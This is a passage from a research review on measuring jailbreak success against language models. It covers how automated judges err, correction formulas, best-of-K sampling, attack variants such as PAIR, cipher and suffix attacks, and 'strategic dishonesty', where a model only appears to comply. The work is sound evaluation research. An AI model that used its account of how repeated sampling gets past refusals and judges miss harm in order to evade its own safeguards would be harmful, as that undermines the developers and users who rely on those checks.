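They also report that full successes made up at most a quarter of the successes for any attack. That share is probably too low. They had people label 400 responses as failures, partial successes or full successes, and JADES downgraded 48 of the 117 full successes to partial ones. People rated 46% of the successes in this set as full, while JADES rated 28% as full. Partial answers are common by either count, but their share depends on how strict the scorer is.

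Other researchers have graded the severity of responses instead of their completeness. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) used human ratings of requests and responses involving sexual content, self-harm, hate or violence. It found that 61% of responses were less severe than the request, 36% were equally severe and 3% were more severe. A binary rate would hide these differences and part of the effect of safe completions, a training method that rewards careful partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that when models trained this way fail, their answers tend to be less severe and harder to act on.

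### From a correct answer to actual harm

Someone still has to act on a harmful answer, and some plans are much harder to carry out than others. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose to include this in the score:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{severity} \times \Pr(\text{execution} \mid \text{response})$$

They estimate the probability that the plan goes ahead by having a language model rate how much money, skill and equipment it would require. They assume that plans that require less are more likely to go ahead. People checked a sample of the ratings.

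By this measure, safety training seems to concentrate on the wrong requests. Among requests of medium severity, one of OpenAI's open-weight models gave harmful answers to 34.4% of those with the lowest cost to carry out and to none of those with the highest. Harmful requests in real chatbot conversations were mostly low-cost, while the requests in four popular benchmarks had average costs about 1.5 times as high. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark and still answer many of the harmful requests that people make in practice.

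Chen and colleagues also scored answers for usefulness. On AdvBench, without any attack, a small Llama model had a success rate of 0.28 but a usefulness score of 0.05. Souly and colleagues had described this gap in 2024, two years before Chen and colleagues published their test.

The formula has two weaknesses as a measure of danger. It treats severity ratings as quantities, so a catastrophe rated 5 counts as only five times as bad as a minor harm rated 1. With a more realistic scale, the rare and costly threats might dominate again, and the models' priorities would look more sensible. The formula also doesn't subtract the harm that would have happened without the model. People often need little help with a plan that anyone can carry out cheaply. To apply the strongest criterion, a tester would have to compare what people can do with and without the model.

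### Willingness and consequence

Someone who blames jailbreaks on poor safety training can accept all of these findings and still count a useless answer as a failure. Developers train models not to help with crimes, so the training has failed if a model tries to help, even if it gets the details wrong. Only those errors make the answer harmless, and the next model will usually make fewer of them.

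Suppose two models each try to answer 80% of harmful requests under attack. The older model gets 10% of its answers right and the newer one 90%, so they correctly answer 8% and 72% of the requests. A tester who counts only correct answers would conclude that the newer model's safety training is far worse, although the two models resist attacks equally well. If better safety training reduced the newer model's attempts to 20% of requests, the model would still correctly answer 18%, more than twice the older model's 8%.

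Evidence on capability strengthens this argument. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, and the JADES rescoring reduced GPT-4's success rate much less than Llama-2's. *HarmProfile* (2026) finds that the harmful outputs of leading models become more harmful and more varied as the models become more capable. Its harm scores depend on StrongREJECT and a model judge, so more convincing writing may account for some of that trend. Still, fixing the training only after jailbroken answers become useful would be too late.

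A response without a refusal isn't always an attempt to help. A model that translates a request back into English may have misunderstood the task, and one that gives deliberately wrong instructions is avoiding the harm the user asked for. To argue that the lack of a refusal shows a disposition to comply, researchers need evidence that the model tried to comply.

Chu and colleagues take the opposite view and consider willingness irrelevant, because an attacker wants a solution. That is reasonable when the question is how much danger an attack creates. Much of the disagreement arises because one camp measures willingness and the other measures consequence, so the same attack can score high on the first and low on the second.

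A model's willingness to help is more relevant than the usefulness of its answer for deciding whether safety training is shallow. Qi and colleagues' theory predicts that a model will keep complying once an attack gets it past the first few tokens, but it doesn't predict whether the answer will be correct. A wrong answer that attempts to help therefore supports the theory as well as an accurate one does. Counting only useful answers would make a model that lacks the relevant knowledge look deeply trained, but counting every non-refusal would include responses that make no attempt to help.

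Strategic dishonesty does not fit easily with the theory that safety training is shallow. The response opens like a compliant one and can pass as a success under the three weakest criteria, but the model withholds the real help later in the answer. Safety training may cause this behaviour, though Panfilov and colleagues found no clear cause. If it does, its influence extends well beyond the opening tokens.

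## How errors by automated judges change the rate

Even when testers agree on which requests are harmful and what counts as a success, the attack success rate can be wrong because an automated judge usually scores the responses and makes mistakes. Flagging harmless responses as harmful raises the rate, and missing harmful ones lowers it. Most judges make both kinds of error, in proportions that can vary with the model being tested and the attack used.

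### The judge-error equation

Suppose an attack really succeeds with probability $\alpha$. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmful. A fraction $\alpha$ of the responses are harmful, and the judge flags TPR of them. The other $1-\alpha$ are harmless, and it flags FPR of those. The expected rate is the sum:

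$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues derive this for attacks with one response per request, and show with it that a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, the attack truly succeeds half the time on each model, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Out of 100 responses from model A, the judge flags 38 of the 50 harmful ones and 8 of the 50 harmless ones (a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16), so the measured ASR is 46%. For model B, it flags 45 of the harmful ones and 15 of the harmless ones (0.90 and 0.30), so the measured ASR is 60%. The judge's errors alone make model B look less safe.

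If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both models, it would shrink a real gap between them but couldn't create one. The measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.6 with either pair of rates, so a true gap of 40 points would be measured as 24.

In the before-and-after experiments by Qi and colleagues, recovery training helped more than the measured drop suggests if GPT-4 made errors at the same rates on both versions of Llama. After training, the measured ASR for short prefills was 2.8%, so at most 2.8% of those responses were false positives. GPT-4 may still have missed harm in the retrained model's responses, and a low ASR can't rule that out.

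Judges' error rates differ between the models they score. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual safe responses for harmful ones. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates probably also differ between attacks. In another study they cite, a judge flagged responses made up entirely of special markers as harmful, and the researchers had to filter them out. Adversarial suffix attacks may produce more nonsense of this kind, which would inflate their measured success rates.

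### Correcting for precision

The direction of the error also depends on the judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 responses from the set HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier itself, and the other three were small general-purpose language models given a short instruction to answer yes or no.

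Human labelers rated about 45% of the responses harmful. The table gives each judge's precision (the share of the responses it flagged that were harmful) and its true positive rate, also called recall. The success rates in the last two columns follow from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | Measured rate | Measured rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
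| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

Someone who used the smallest Qwen model as the judge would report that these attacks almost never work, while someone who used the classifier would report that they work more than half the time.

Gao recommends that papers also report the ASR multiplied by the judge's precision. The judge-error equation shows what this correction does. Precision is the harmful part of what the judge flags divided by everything it flags, so

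$$\text{ASR} \times \text{precision} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha$$

Multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision gives a figure close to the truth only if the judge catches nearly all the harm. The HarmBench classifier does, and its rate falls from 53% to 44%. Phi's measured rate was already too low, and the correction lowers it further, from 36% to 29%. Multiplying by precision can never raise a rate, and Gao acknowledges that it doesn't fix low recall.

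To recover $\alpha$, the tester also has to divide by the true positive rate, which turns Phi's 29% back into 45%. Rearranging the judge-error equation gives the same result without using precision:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The formula corrects the 46% and 60% in the earlier example to 50% each. In practice nobody knows the two error rates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled, and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate.

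*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is so weak that TPR − FPR is small. For the smallest Qwen model, that difference is only about 0.05, so a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of about 19 points in the estimate.

Gao's results don't show that classifiers are generally better judges than language models, although Gao recommends them. The language models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the wording may explain some of the harm they missed. Gao also tested the HarmBench classifier on its own developers' validation data. In the JailbreakBench comparison, a much larger language model agreed with experts more often than this classifier did. Presentation alone can also sway a judge, as *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) showed.

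### The "Coin Flip" audit

The same HarmBench classifier did far worse in the largest of these audits, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The labels describe whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

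The main test used 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. The four judges, which were safety classifiers or similar models from earlier research, did only slightly better on average. The HarmBench classifier had been 90% accurate in Gao's test, but here its accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests to 58% on those of a larger Gemma model.

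A different cut-off wouldn't have helped much. For JailJudge, another of the four, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen harmful response from Llama gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It did so 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would give 50%, so no cut-off could reliably separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

Testers sometimes use several judges and trust the verdict when they agree. To check whether this is safe, Schwinn and colleagues defined a concordance score,

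$$S = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of judges that label a response harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and a tie 0. For several requests the average score was close to 1, but the judges were consistently wrong. They also tended to fail on the same responses. Where the other three judges had all been wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. If the judges had made their errors independently, it would have stayed near 50%. Agreement among these judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

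The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but fell to last place after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries again, in this case up to 10,000 times, so false positives can accumulate. The researchers advise testers to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if one quirk of wording causes all the false positives on a request.

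### Limits of the audit

The audit's finding of near-chance accuracy is compatible with the high agreement that developers usually report for their judges, because the audit covered mostly hard cases. Before any labelling, Schwinn and colleagues ran all the responses through a separate judge trained on the StrongREJECT scoring method, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, of which 800 are plain refusals that every judge gets right. If a judge is right about only 55% of the other 200, its overall accuracy is still 91%. The audit's figures therefore don't measure accuracy on a whole test. But errors on the hard cases distort an ASR far more than the 91% would suggest, because an ASR is a count of flagged responses.

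The audit also provides little evidence about missed harm, because nobody labelled the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had filtered out. Schwinn and colleagues explain that labelling them would have used up their budget on obvious refusals, which is reasonable. But it means they can estimate only the filter's precision, and correcting for precision can only lower a success rate. The audit is good evidence that some success rates are inflated, but it can't show whether others are too low.

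The published label breakdown also contains a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues list 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. They probably swapped the percentages, because they also report that labels become rarer from 1 to 5. If so, only about one in five flagged responses was harmful. If they swapped the counts instead, nearly four in five were harmful, and the filter looks much better. The ICML 2026 abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* repeats the total without a breakdown, and the researchers don't appear to have published a correction. The mistake doesn't affect the balanced test, which used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

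Some of the measured error may also be disagreement about what counts as harmful. The human labellers counted a response as harmful even if it only partly complied and included a disclaimer, but a classifier built around different rules might not.

### Judges that miss harm

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their automated judge for both missed harm and false alarms. In FAR.AI's tests of leading commercial models, a language model scored each response on how far it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. They counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if all three scores were high enough, then compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The combined judge flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

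With these error rates, an attack that succeeds half the time would have a measured ASR of about 39%. Only attacks with a true success rate below about 9% would look more successful than they are. This pattern makes sense for a judge of this design, since a single low score is enough for a real success to be counted as a failure. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a field such as biology, so the judge's errors could keep an attack that meets this threshold from being counted as universal.

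The judge's errors varied much less across models than across subjects. It missed 24.7% of real jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3, so these errors should barely affect a comparison between the two. But it missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If attacks succeeded half the time in both fields, the measured rates would be about 34% and 45%, and biology would seem better protected than it is.

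*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a large error in the other direction. The researchers audited responses from 150 models to two sets of adversarial prompts. Their automated judge labelled 54.9% of the responses as safety failures, while people labelled 29.7% as failures. False positives made up 25.9% of all responses, and false negatives made up 0.7%. Correcting these errors would cut the measured failure rate almost in half.

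A reader who knows only that a language model did the scoring can't tell whether the attack success rate is too high or too low. A strict judge can make a poorly defended model look safer than it is. Critics of attack success rates tend to focus on inflated ones, which keyword matching usually does produce.

Sizeable errors by an automated judge don't always change a comparison. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use pictures, had one person label 250 responses from four experimental conditions. The judge agreed with that person only 80% of the time, partly because the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. Using the human labels would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points, but none of the main rankings. The researchers were right to check whether the error differed between conditions, because an average error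 rate would not have shown whether the rankings held.

### Scanners and their judges

Companies don't always choose a judge deliberately. Many use scanners, programs that send a model a large collection of known attacks and report a success rate for each type. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested Garak, a widely used open scanner. Most of Garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain words. The researchers ran 25 types of attack on three models, then scored the same set of about 23,000 responses with both Garak's judges and a general-purpose language model.

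The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the responses for 22 of the 25 types, and on more than half for six types. The success rates may have differed by less, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge can get the same overall rate as people do and still be wrong about many individual responses. If the mix of responses changes, the errors may no longer cancel out.

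To find out which method was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the responses for the 22 unstable types. The language-model judge's verdicts matched GPT-5.2's 89% of the time and those of Garak's own judges 72%, although Garak's did better on four types. For the "misleading" attack type, the verdicts of Garak's judge matched only 2% of the time. Random mistakes can't explain so low a rate, so Garak's judge and GPT-5.2 probably define success in opposite ways.

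Replacing the few worst judges raised agreement from 72% to about 82% and added only 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of them added $5.25 and was slightly less accurate than keeping a few of the originals. A majority vote among three language models was no better than the best of the three alone.

The accuracy figures are less certain than they look because they measure agreement with another language model, used as a checker. Erez and colleagues compared this checker with human labels on only 200 responses, about eight per type of attack, all labelled by the first author. The checker matched 93% of the labels. It may make the same mistakes as the language-model judge, as the judges in the "Coin Flip" audit did with each other, and that would make the 89% figure too high. Erez and colleagues also report that a success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction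 depending on the judge. This range assumes that every disagreement with the checker moves the rate in the same direction, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical error.

### Validating a judge by model and attack

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers report a judge's performance separately for each model and each attack. This takes far more labelling than most studies do. Estimating a true positive rate of about 80% to within ten points requires roughly 60 responses that really are harmful, and estimating the false positive rate as precisely can take as many harmless ones. With four models and five attacks, the 20 combinations would need around 2,400 labels. If a well-defended model gives a harmful response only 1% of the time, someone would have to read about 6,000 randomly sampled responses to find 60 harmful ones.

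Testers can save effort by labelling a larger share of the responses that the judge flagged, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose the judge flags as spoilers 100 of 1,000 responses from the model trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The tester reads 50 flagged responses and finds 40 real spoilers, then reads 50 unflagged ones and finds 5. Each flagged response in the sample represents two in the full set, and each unflagged one represents 18, so the full set contains about 80 spoilers that the judge caught and 90 that it missed. The judge's true positive rate is therefore about 47%, whereas the unweighted sample would give 89% (40 of 45). The true spoiler rate is about 17%, compared with a measured 10%. Multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision of 80% would give only 8%, because that calculation leaves out the spoilers the judge missed.

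The validation by Timm and colleagues is one of the more careful ones. For the two models that attacks often succeeded against, they labelled 400 responses, balanced between those the judge had flagged and those it hadn't, and spread across subjects. For two models that rarely failed, they labelled 100 randomly chosen responses each. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers then relabelled every response on which the judge and the people disagreed, without seeing the earlier labels.

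The recheck covered only disagreements between the person and the judge, so cases where both made the same mistake stayed in the data. The published error rates describe a labelled sample that was balanced by the judge's own verdict, so the share of missed jailbreaks in the full test could be higher. The sample from the two well-defended models must contain few real jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about missed harm. Attack techniques were also chosen at random, and error rates aren't reported for each one, so the validation supports comparisons between models better than comparisons between attacks.

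Reusing an old validation is risky. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, testers can apply one calibration set to several models only if they assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. That assumption fails in the example of two equally vulnerable models. An alternative method, PPI++, needs new labels for every model it evaluates. Nguyen and colleagues add that if an attack collects many responses and keeps the best, researchers should validate the whole procedure, including the choice of response. They also want tests of whether a judge's verdict stays the same when only the formatting changes.

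Human labels also have weaknesses. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often validate model judges against human ratings without checking whether those ratings are consistent or measure the intended thing. Instructions to raters are often vague, and researchers who reuse a dataset may change the definitions or the scale. In jailbreak research, the "Coin Flip" labellers accepted an attempt to comply, while those at FAR.AI wanted specific, actionable guidance. The same verdicts from a judge could therefore have high precision by one standard and low precision by the other.

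Large gaps take far fewer labels to confirm. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured a rate of 94% for DeepSeek's model and 8% for US models. If someone read 30 random flagged responses from the DeepSeek model and found them all harmful, the judge's precision would very likely be above 90%. The true rate would then be at least about 85%, since overlooked harm could only raise it. If 30 random unflagged responses from the US models were all harmless, their true rate would probably be below about 17%. These 60 labels would be enough to confirm a gap of that size, but for two models with measured rates of 46% and 60%, they would leave it largely unclear which true rate is higher.

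## How many attempts count, and how strong the attacker is

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate (ASR) can go from a few percent to nearly 100% depending on how many responses the tester lets the attacker collect for each request. Best-of-K scoring counts a request as a success if any of K responses is harmful, so the ASR can only rise or stay the same as K grows. One response per request isn't enough to predict how fast it rises.

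### The repeated-attempt formula

Suppose an attack on one particular request succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. Each try fails with probability $1-p$, so all K fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 0.01, the formula gives 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392, although each try has the same chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks, in which each try builds on the one before.

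For a whole prompt set, $p$ differs from request to request, and the expected ASR is the average of the formula over all $n$ requests:

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

Two hypothetical models are trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and an attacker asks each about 50 novels. The first gives away the ending on 20% of tries, whichever novel it is. The second always gives away the endings of ten of the novels and never those of the other 40. With one try per novel, the attacker's expected success rate is 20% for both models. With ten tries, it rises to $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, for the first model and stays at 20% for the second.

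A reader who asks once about a random novel is equally likely to get a spoiler from either model. If the reader keeps asking about each novel, one model will eventually reveal nearly every ending, but with the other, asking again won't reveal any more.

### Growth with the number of tries

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and the requests that almost never succeed determine how the rate behaves after many tries. For any one request, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially, but the average of that chance over many requests often shrinks much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that this happens because the easy requests succeed early, and the average then depends on a small group with tiny success probabilities. Llama 3 8B had no such group. Every request succeeded within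 the number of tries allowed, and its ASR rose faster than those of the other models.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea to forecast the ASR after 1,000 tries from only 100. They assumed that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Their forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Forecasts made by putting each request's observed success rate straight into the formula were off by 12 points on average and were usually too low. That method gives a request with no successes in 100 tries a zero chance of ever succeeding, but a request with a 3% chance of success on each try will fail 100 times in a row about once in 20 cases.

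They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with K, even when both attacks get the same K. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse on one try than an attack that adds a suffix written by a trained model. By the 15th try, the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 tries it led 93% to 75%. A second judge gave 89% and 72%. Matching the number of tries makes a comparison fairer, but the winner may still depend on the number chosen.

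Forecasts far beyond the tested range are less reliable. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed power law that earlier researchers fitted to such curves and argues that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. The disagreement is about how many requests are extremely resistant, which is what a small test measures worst. According to *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), much of the increase comes between small and moderate numbers of samples, so a tester who can't run thousands of tries still learns a lot by running more than one.

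### 89% against 31%

The mismatched comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised came from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and samples responses under many randomness settings. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an adversarial suffix attack, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But for each request, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the suffix attack got a single response. Any request with a success probability of at least 1% would succeed at least 98% of the time in 392 tries, so much of the 58-point gap could come from the extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also try 392 of the 500 suffixes produced during the suffix attack's search.

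Another way to measure effort is to count how many times an attack runs the model. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 runs for a suffix search with default settings before it produces its one response. Generating 392 responses of 500 tokens each would take 196,000 runs, one per token. An attacker with limited computing power might therefore consider the two attacks roughly equal in effort, but an attacker who can send only a few messages would not. Researchers who claim that one attack is more effective have to say which attacker they mean.

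### Asking again without a jailbreak

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 requests, collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

The success probabilities of individual requests explain the difference. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others rose from practically zero to slightly above it. The average barely changed, while the number of requests with some chance of success grew. On the smaller 7B model, the single-try rate rose more clearly with temperature, so in some models randomness also makes each response less safe.

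In another test, they asked Llama 2 7B each of the 160 questions from the audit of usage policies 50 times, with no jailbreak and at a temperature of 2.0. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the questions. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for this model with one response per question, and 88% for the strongest of their 17 jailbreaks. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%, which is lower than the rate from asking 50 times without a jailbreak.

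The 83% is a poor estimate of how often Llama 2 can be made to give real help with a crime. Many of the questions were harmless, such a high temperature can produce incoherent text, and the judge was not the one Chu and colleagues had used. Nguyen and colleagues repeated each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature and estimated that about 42% of requests really succeeded at least once. The 83% is still useful as a baseline, because the ASR of an attack that gets 50 tries should be compared with that of 50 plain repeats under the same settings and judge. Both groups want this baseline to become standard, since without it nobody can tell how much of a jailbreak's success comes from the jailbreak itself.

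### Many versions of one attack

Most attacks have adjustable settings, such as the style of the prompt or the number of revisions, and researchers often report only the best result. Maple and colleagues tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. They ran PAIR, in which another model revises the prompt, with nine settings, and an attack that teaches the target model a cipher and sends the request in code, with 36 settings.

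| Attack and model | Best setting | Average setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Cipher, Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

They propose publishing two figures beside the best rate. Union coverage is the last column, the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. The variant sensitivity measure is

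$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

An attack's sensitivity is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of them works. Suppose two attacks have best rates of 80% and 50%, with sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their average rates are then 16% and 40%, so the attack with the lower best rate is the better choice for someone who doesn't know which setting to use.

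Maple and colleagues argue that the success rate of the best single setting understates the danger, even if attackers look for that setting, because they can also try several settings on the same request. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single setting succeeded on 17 of the 100 requests, but 43 were at risk from an attacker who tried several.

They also argue that the settings complement each other because each one breaks different requests. The data don't establish this, because union coverage, the share of requests that at least one setting breaks, is itself a best-of-K count. With one round of revision on Mistral, the three versions of PAIR succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one version succeeded on 48%. If success were random and didn't depend on the request, at least one of three tries at those rates would succeed on $1 - 0.81 \times 0.83 \times 0.76$, or 49%, of requests.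 Running the same version three times might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test this.

The average has a weakness too, because it depends on which settings the researchers include. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 cipher settings never succeeded. Adding more such settings would lower the average further without making the model any safer. The strongest part of the proposal is therefore to publish the result for every setting and every request. Researchers who tuned an attack have usually generated these responses already, and readers could use the results to calculate whichever rate they need. Maple and colleagues tested only small open models, so the size of the gaps may differ in larger ones.

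### Weak attacks and false reassurance

Generous scoring and many attempts raise an attack success rate, but a weak attack lowers it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers will overrate a defence if they rely on fixed lists of old attacks or on attacks not adapted to that defence.

Beyer and colleagues describe several ways this can happen by accident. In one of their tests, a mistake in handling an invisible space character cut the success rate of a suffix attack by 28%. Suffix attacks also usually try to make the model begin its reply with a set phrase. A model that would naturally agree in different wording is harder to steer towards that phrase, so it looks more robust than it is. R2D2, a model trained against suffix attacks, is fairly resistant to other attacks that aim for the same opening but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which doesn't depend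 on a set phrase.

Many researchers also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes results easy to reproduce, but repeating a request produces the same answer and so adds no information. Chatbots normally sample their answers, so a model that always refuses under greedy decoding may still sometimes comply in use.

A tester can confirm a high attack success rate by reading the responses scored as successful. For a low rate, reading the responses scored as refusals can uncover harm that the judge missed, but it can't show what a better attack would have achieved. A low rate is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the attackers were competent and tried hard.

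### Suppressed answers or an artefact of counting

Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether safety training only makes harmful answers rarer, which they call "probabilistic suppression", or whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are an artefact. False positives accumulate over many samples, but people can remove them by reading the answers, and the genuine successes still need an explanation.

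Research on unlearning, which is further training to make a model forget particular information, allows a cleaner test because the answers are easy to check. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew many samples from models that seemed to have forgotten certain facts and scored the most revealing answer. With almost every unlearning method, the facts resurfaced as they drew more samples. When a sample happened to start with the first token of a forgotten answer, the model continued with high confidence, much as Qi and colleagues describe for harmful answers that get past the refusal. The exception was a method that repeatedly samples the model during training and trains it against the worst leaks. On one benchmark, a model trained this way leaked almost nothing even after 128 samples.

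One of their examples supports the counting explanation, though. Models were asked which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. Three models that had gone through unlearning gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples, but so did a comparison model that had been retrained without the material. It is not hard to guess a number close to 666 by chance in 64 tries. To show that a model has kept an answer, testers need evidence that it gives the answer more often than a model that never learned it. Jailbreak studies almost never include such a comparison.

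The number of tries doesn't fully explain success rates, because models given the same number can end up with very different rates. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that used up to 7,200 random variations of each request. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests for Llama 2 7B, but on only 14% after a different kind of safety training. The same training cut the rate for the small Gemma 2 model from 82% to 12%. Another method lowered Llama 2's rate to 58%, and the rate had stopped rising by 6,000 tries. The recovery training of Qi and colleagues also made repeated sampling much less successful.

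The formula explains why the curve climbs, but the model's training strongly affects where it ends up. A request that still fails after 7,200 independent tries very probably has a success probability below 0.05%. At that level, whether we call the harmful answer suppressed or removed makes little practical difference. Ordinary safety training seems to suppress harmful answers rather than remove them, since genuine harmful answers do appear when people repeat a request often enough.

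### A rate for each kind of attacker

The single-try rate, measured at the settings people actually use, is the right measure for ordinary users who ask once and accept the answer. It can also be used to estimate the expected total harm. A service that receives a million harmful requests and answers 1% of them gives 10,000 harmful answers, whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated on a few topics.

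A best-of-K rate with a large K is more realistic for someone who runs an open model at home, because nobody limits the number of tries. Union coverage is also relevant, because they can switch between attacks and settings. But best-of-K scoring assumes that the attacker can recognise the successful response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the rate fell only modestly when a separate scoring model, rather than the judge, chose the response, so picking out a harmful-looking answer is easy enough to automate. It is much harder to tell whether an answer is correct, and an amateur with 392 sets of instructions may have no idea which of them would work. For that person, the best-of-392 rate overstates the danger.

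Attackers who use an online service may get fewer tries, because the provider can notice hundreds of nearly identical requests and block the account. Beyer and colleagues note that a few carefully prepared prompts may then be more effective than thousands of hastily written ones. The relevant figure is the finished prompt's success rate over the few tries the provider would tolerate, even if preparing it took a lot of work elsewhere. Knowing the cost and time needed to break the system may be more useful to the provider than any percentage.

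To tell whether a new version of a model is safer, developers should either fix the number of tries and compare success rates, or fix a success rate and compare the tries needed to reach it. Feng and colleagues measured the tries needed for the letter-changing attack on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it took 484 per request to succeed on 95% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against the number of tries, so readers can find the figure for the attacker they are worried about. For the two detective-novel models, both curves would start at 20%, but one would pass 89% at the tenth try while the other would stay at 20%.

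## Whether a real success shows that training was shallow

Suppose a tester has ruled out the measurement problems: the request is harmful, the model gave real help within a few tries, and a person has read the answer. The safety training failed in that case, but it may not be shallow, because several other faults would also produce high success rates.

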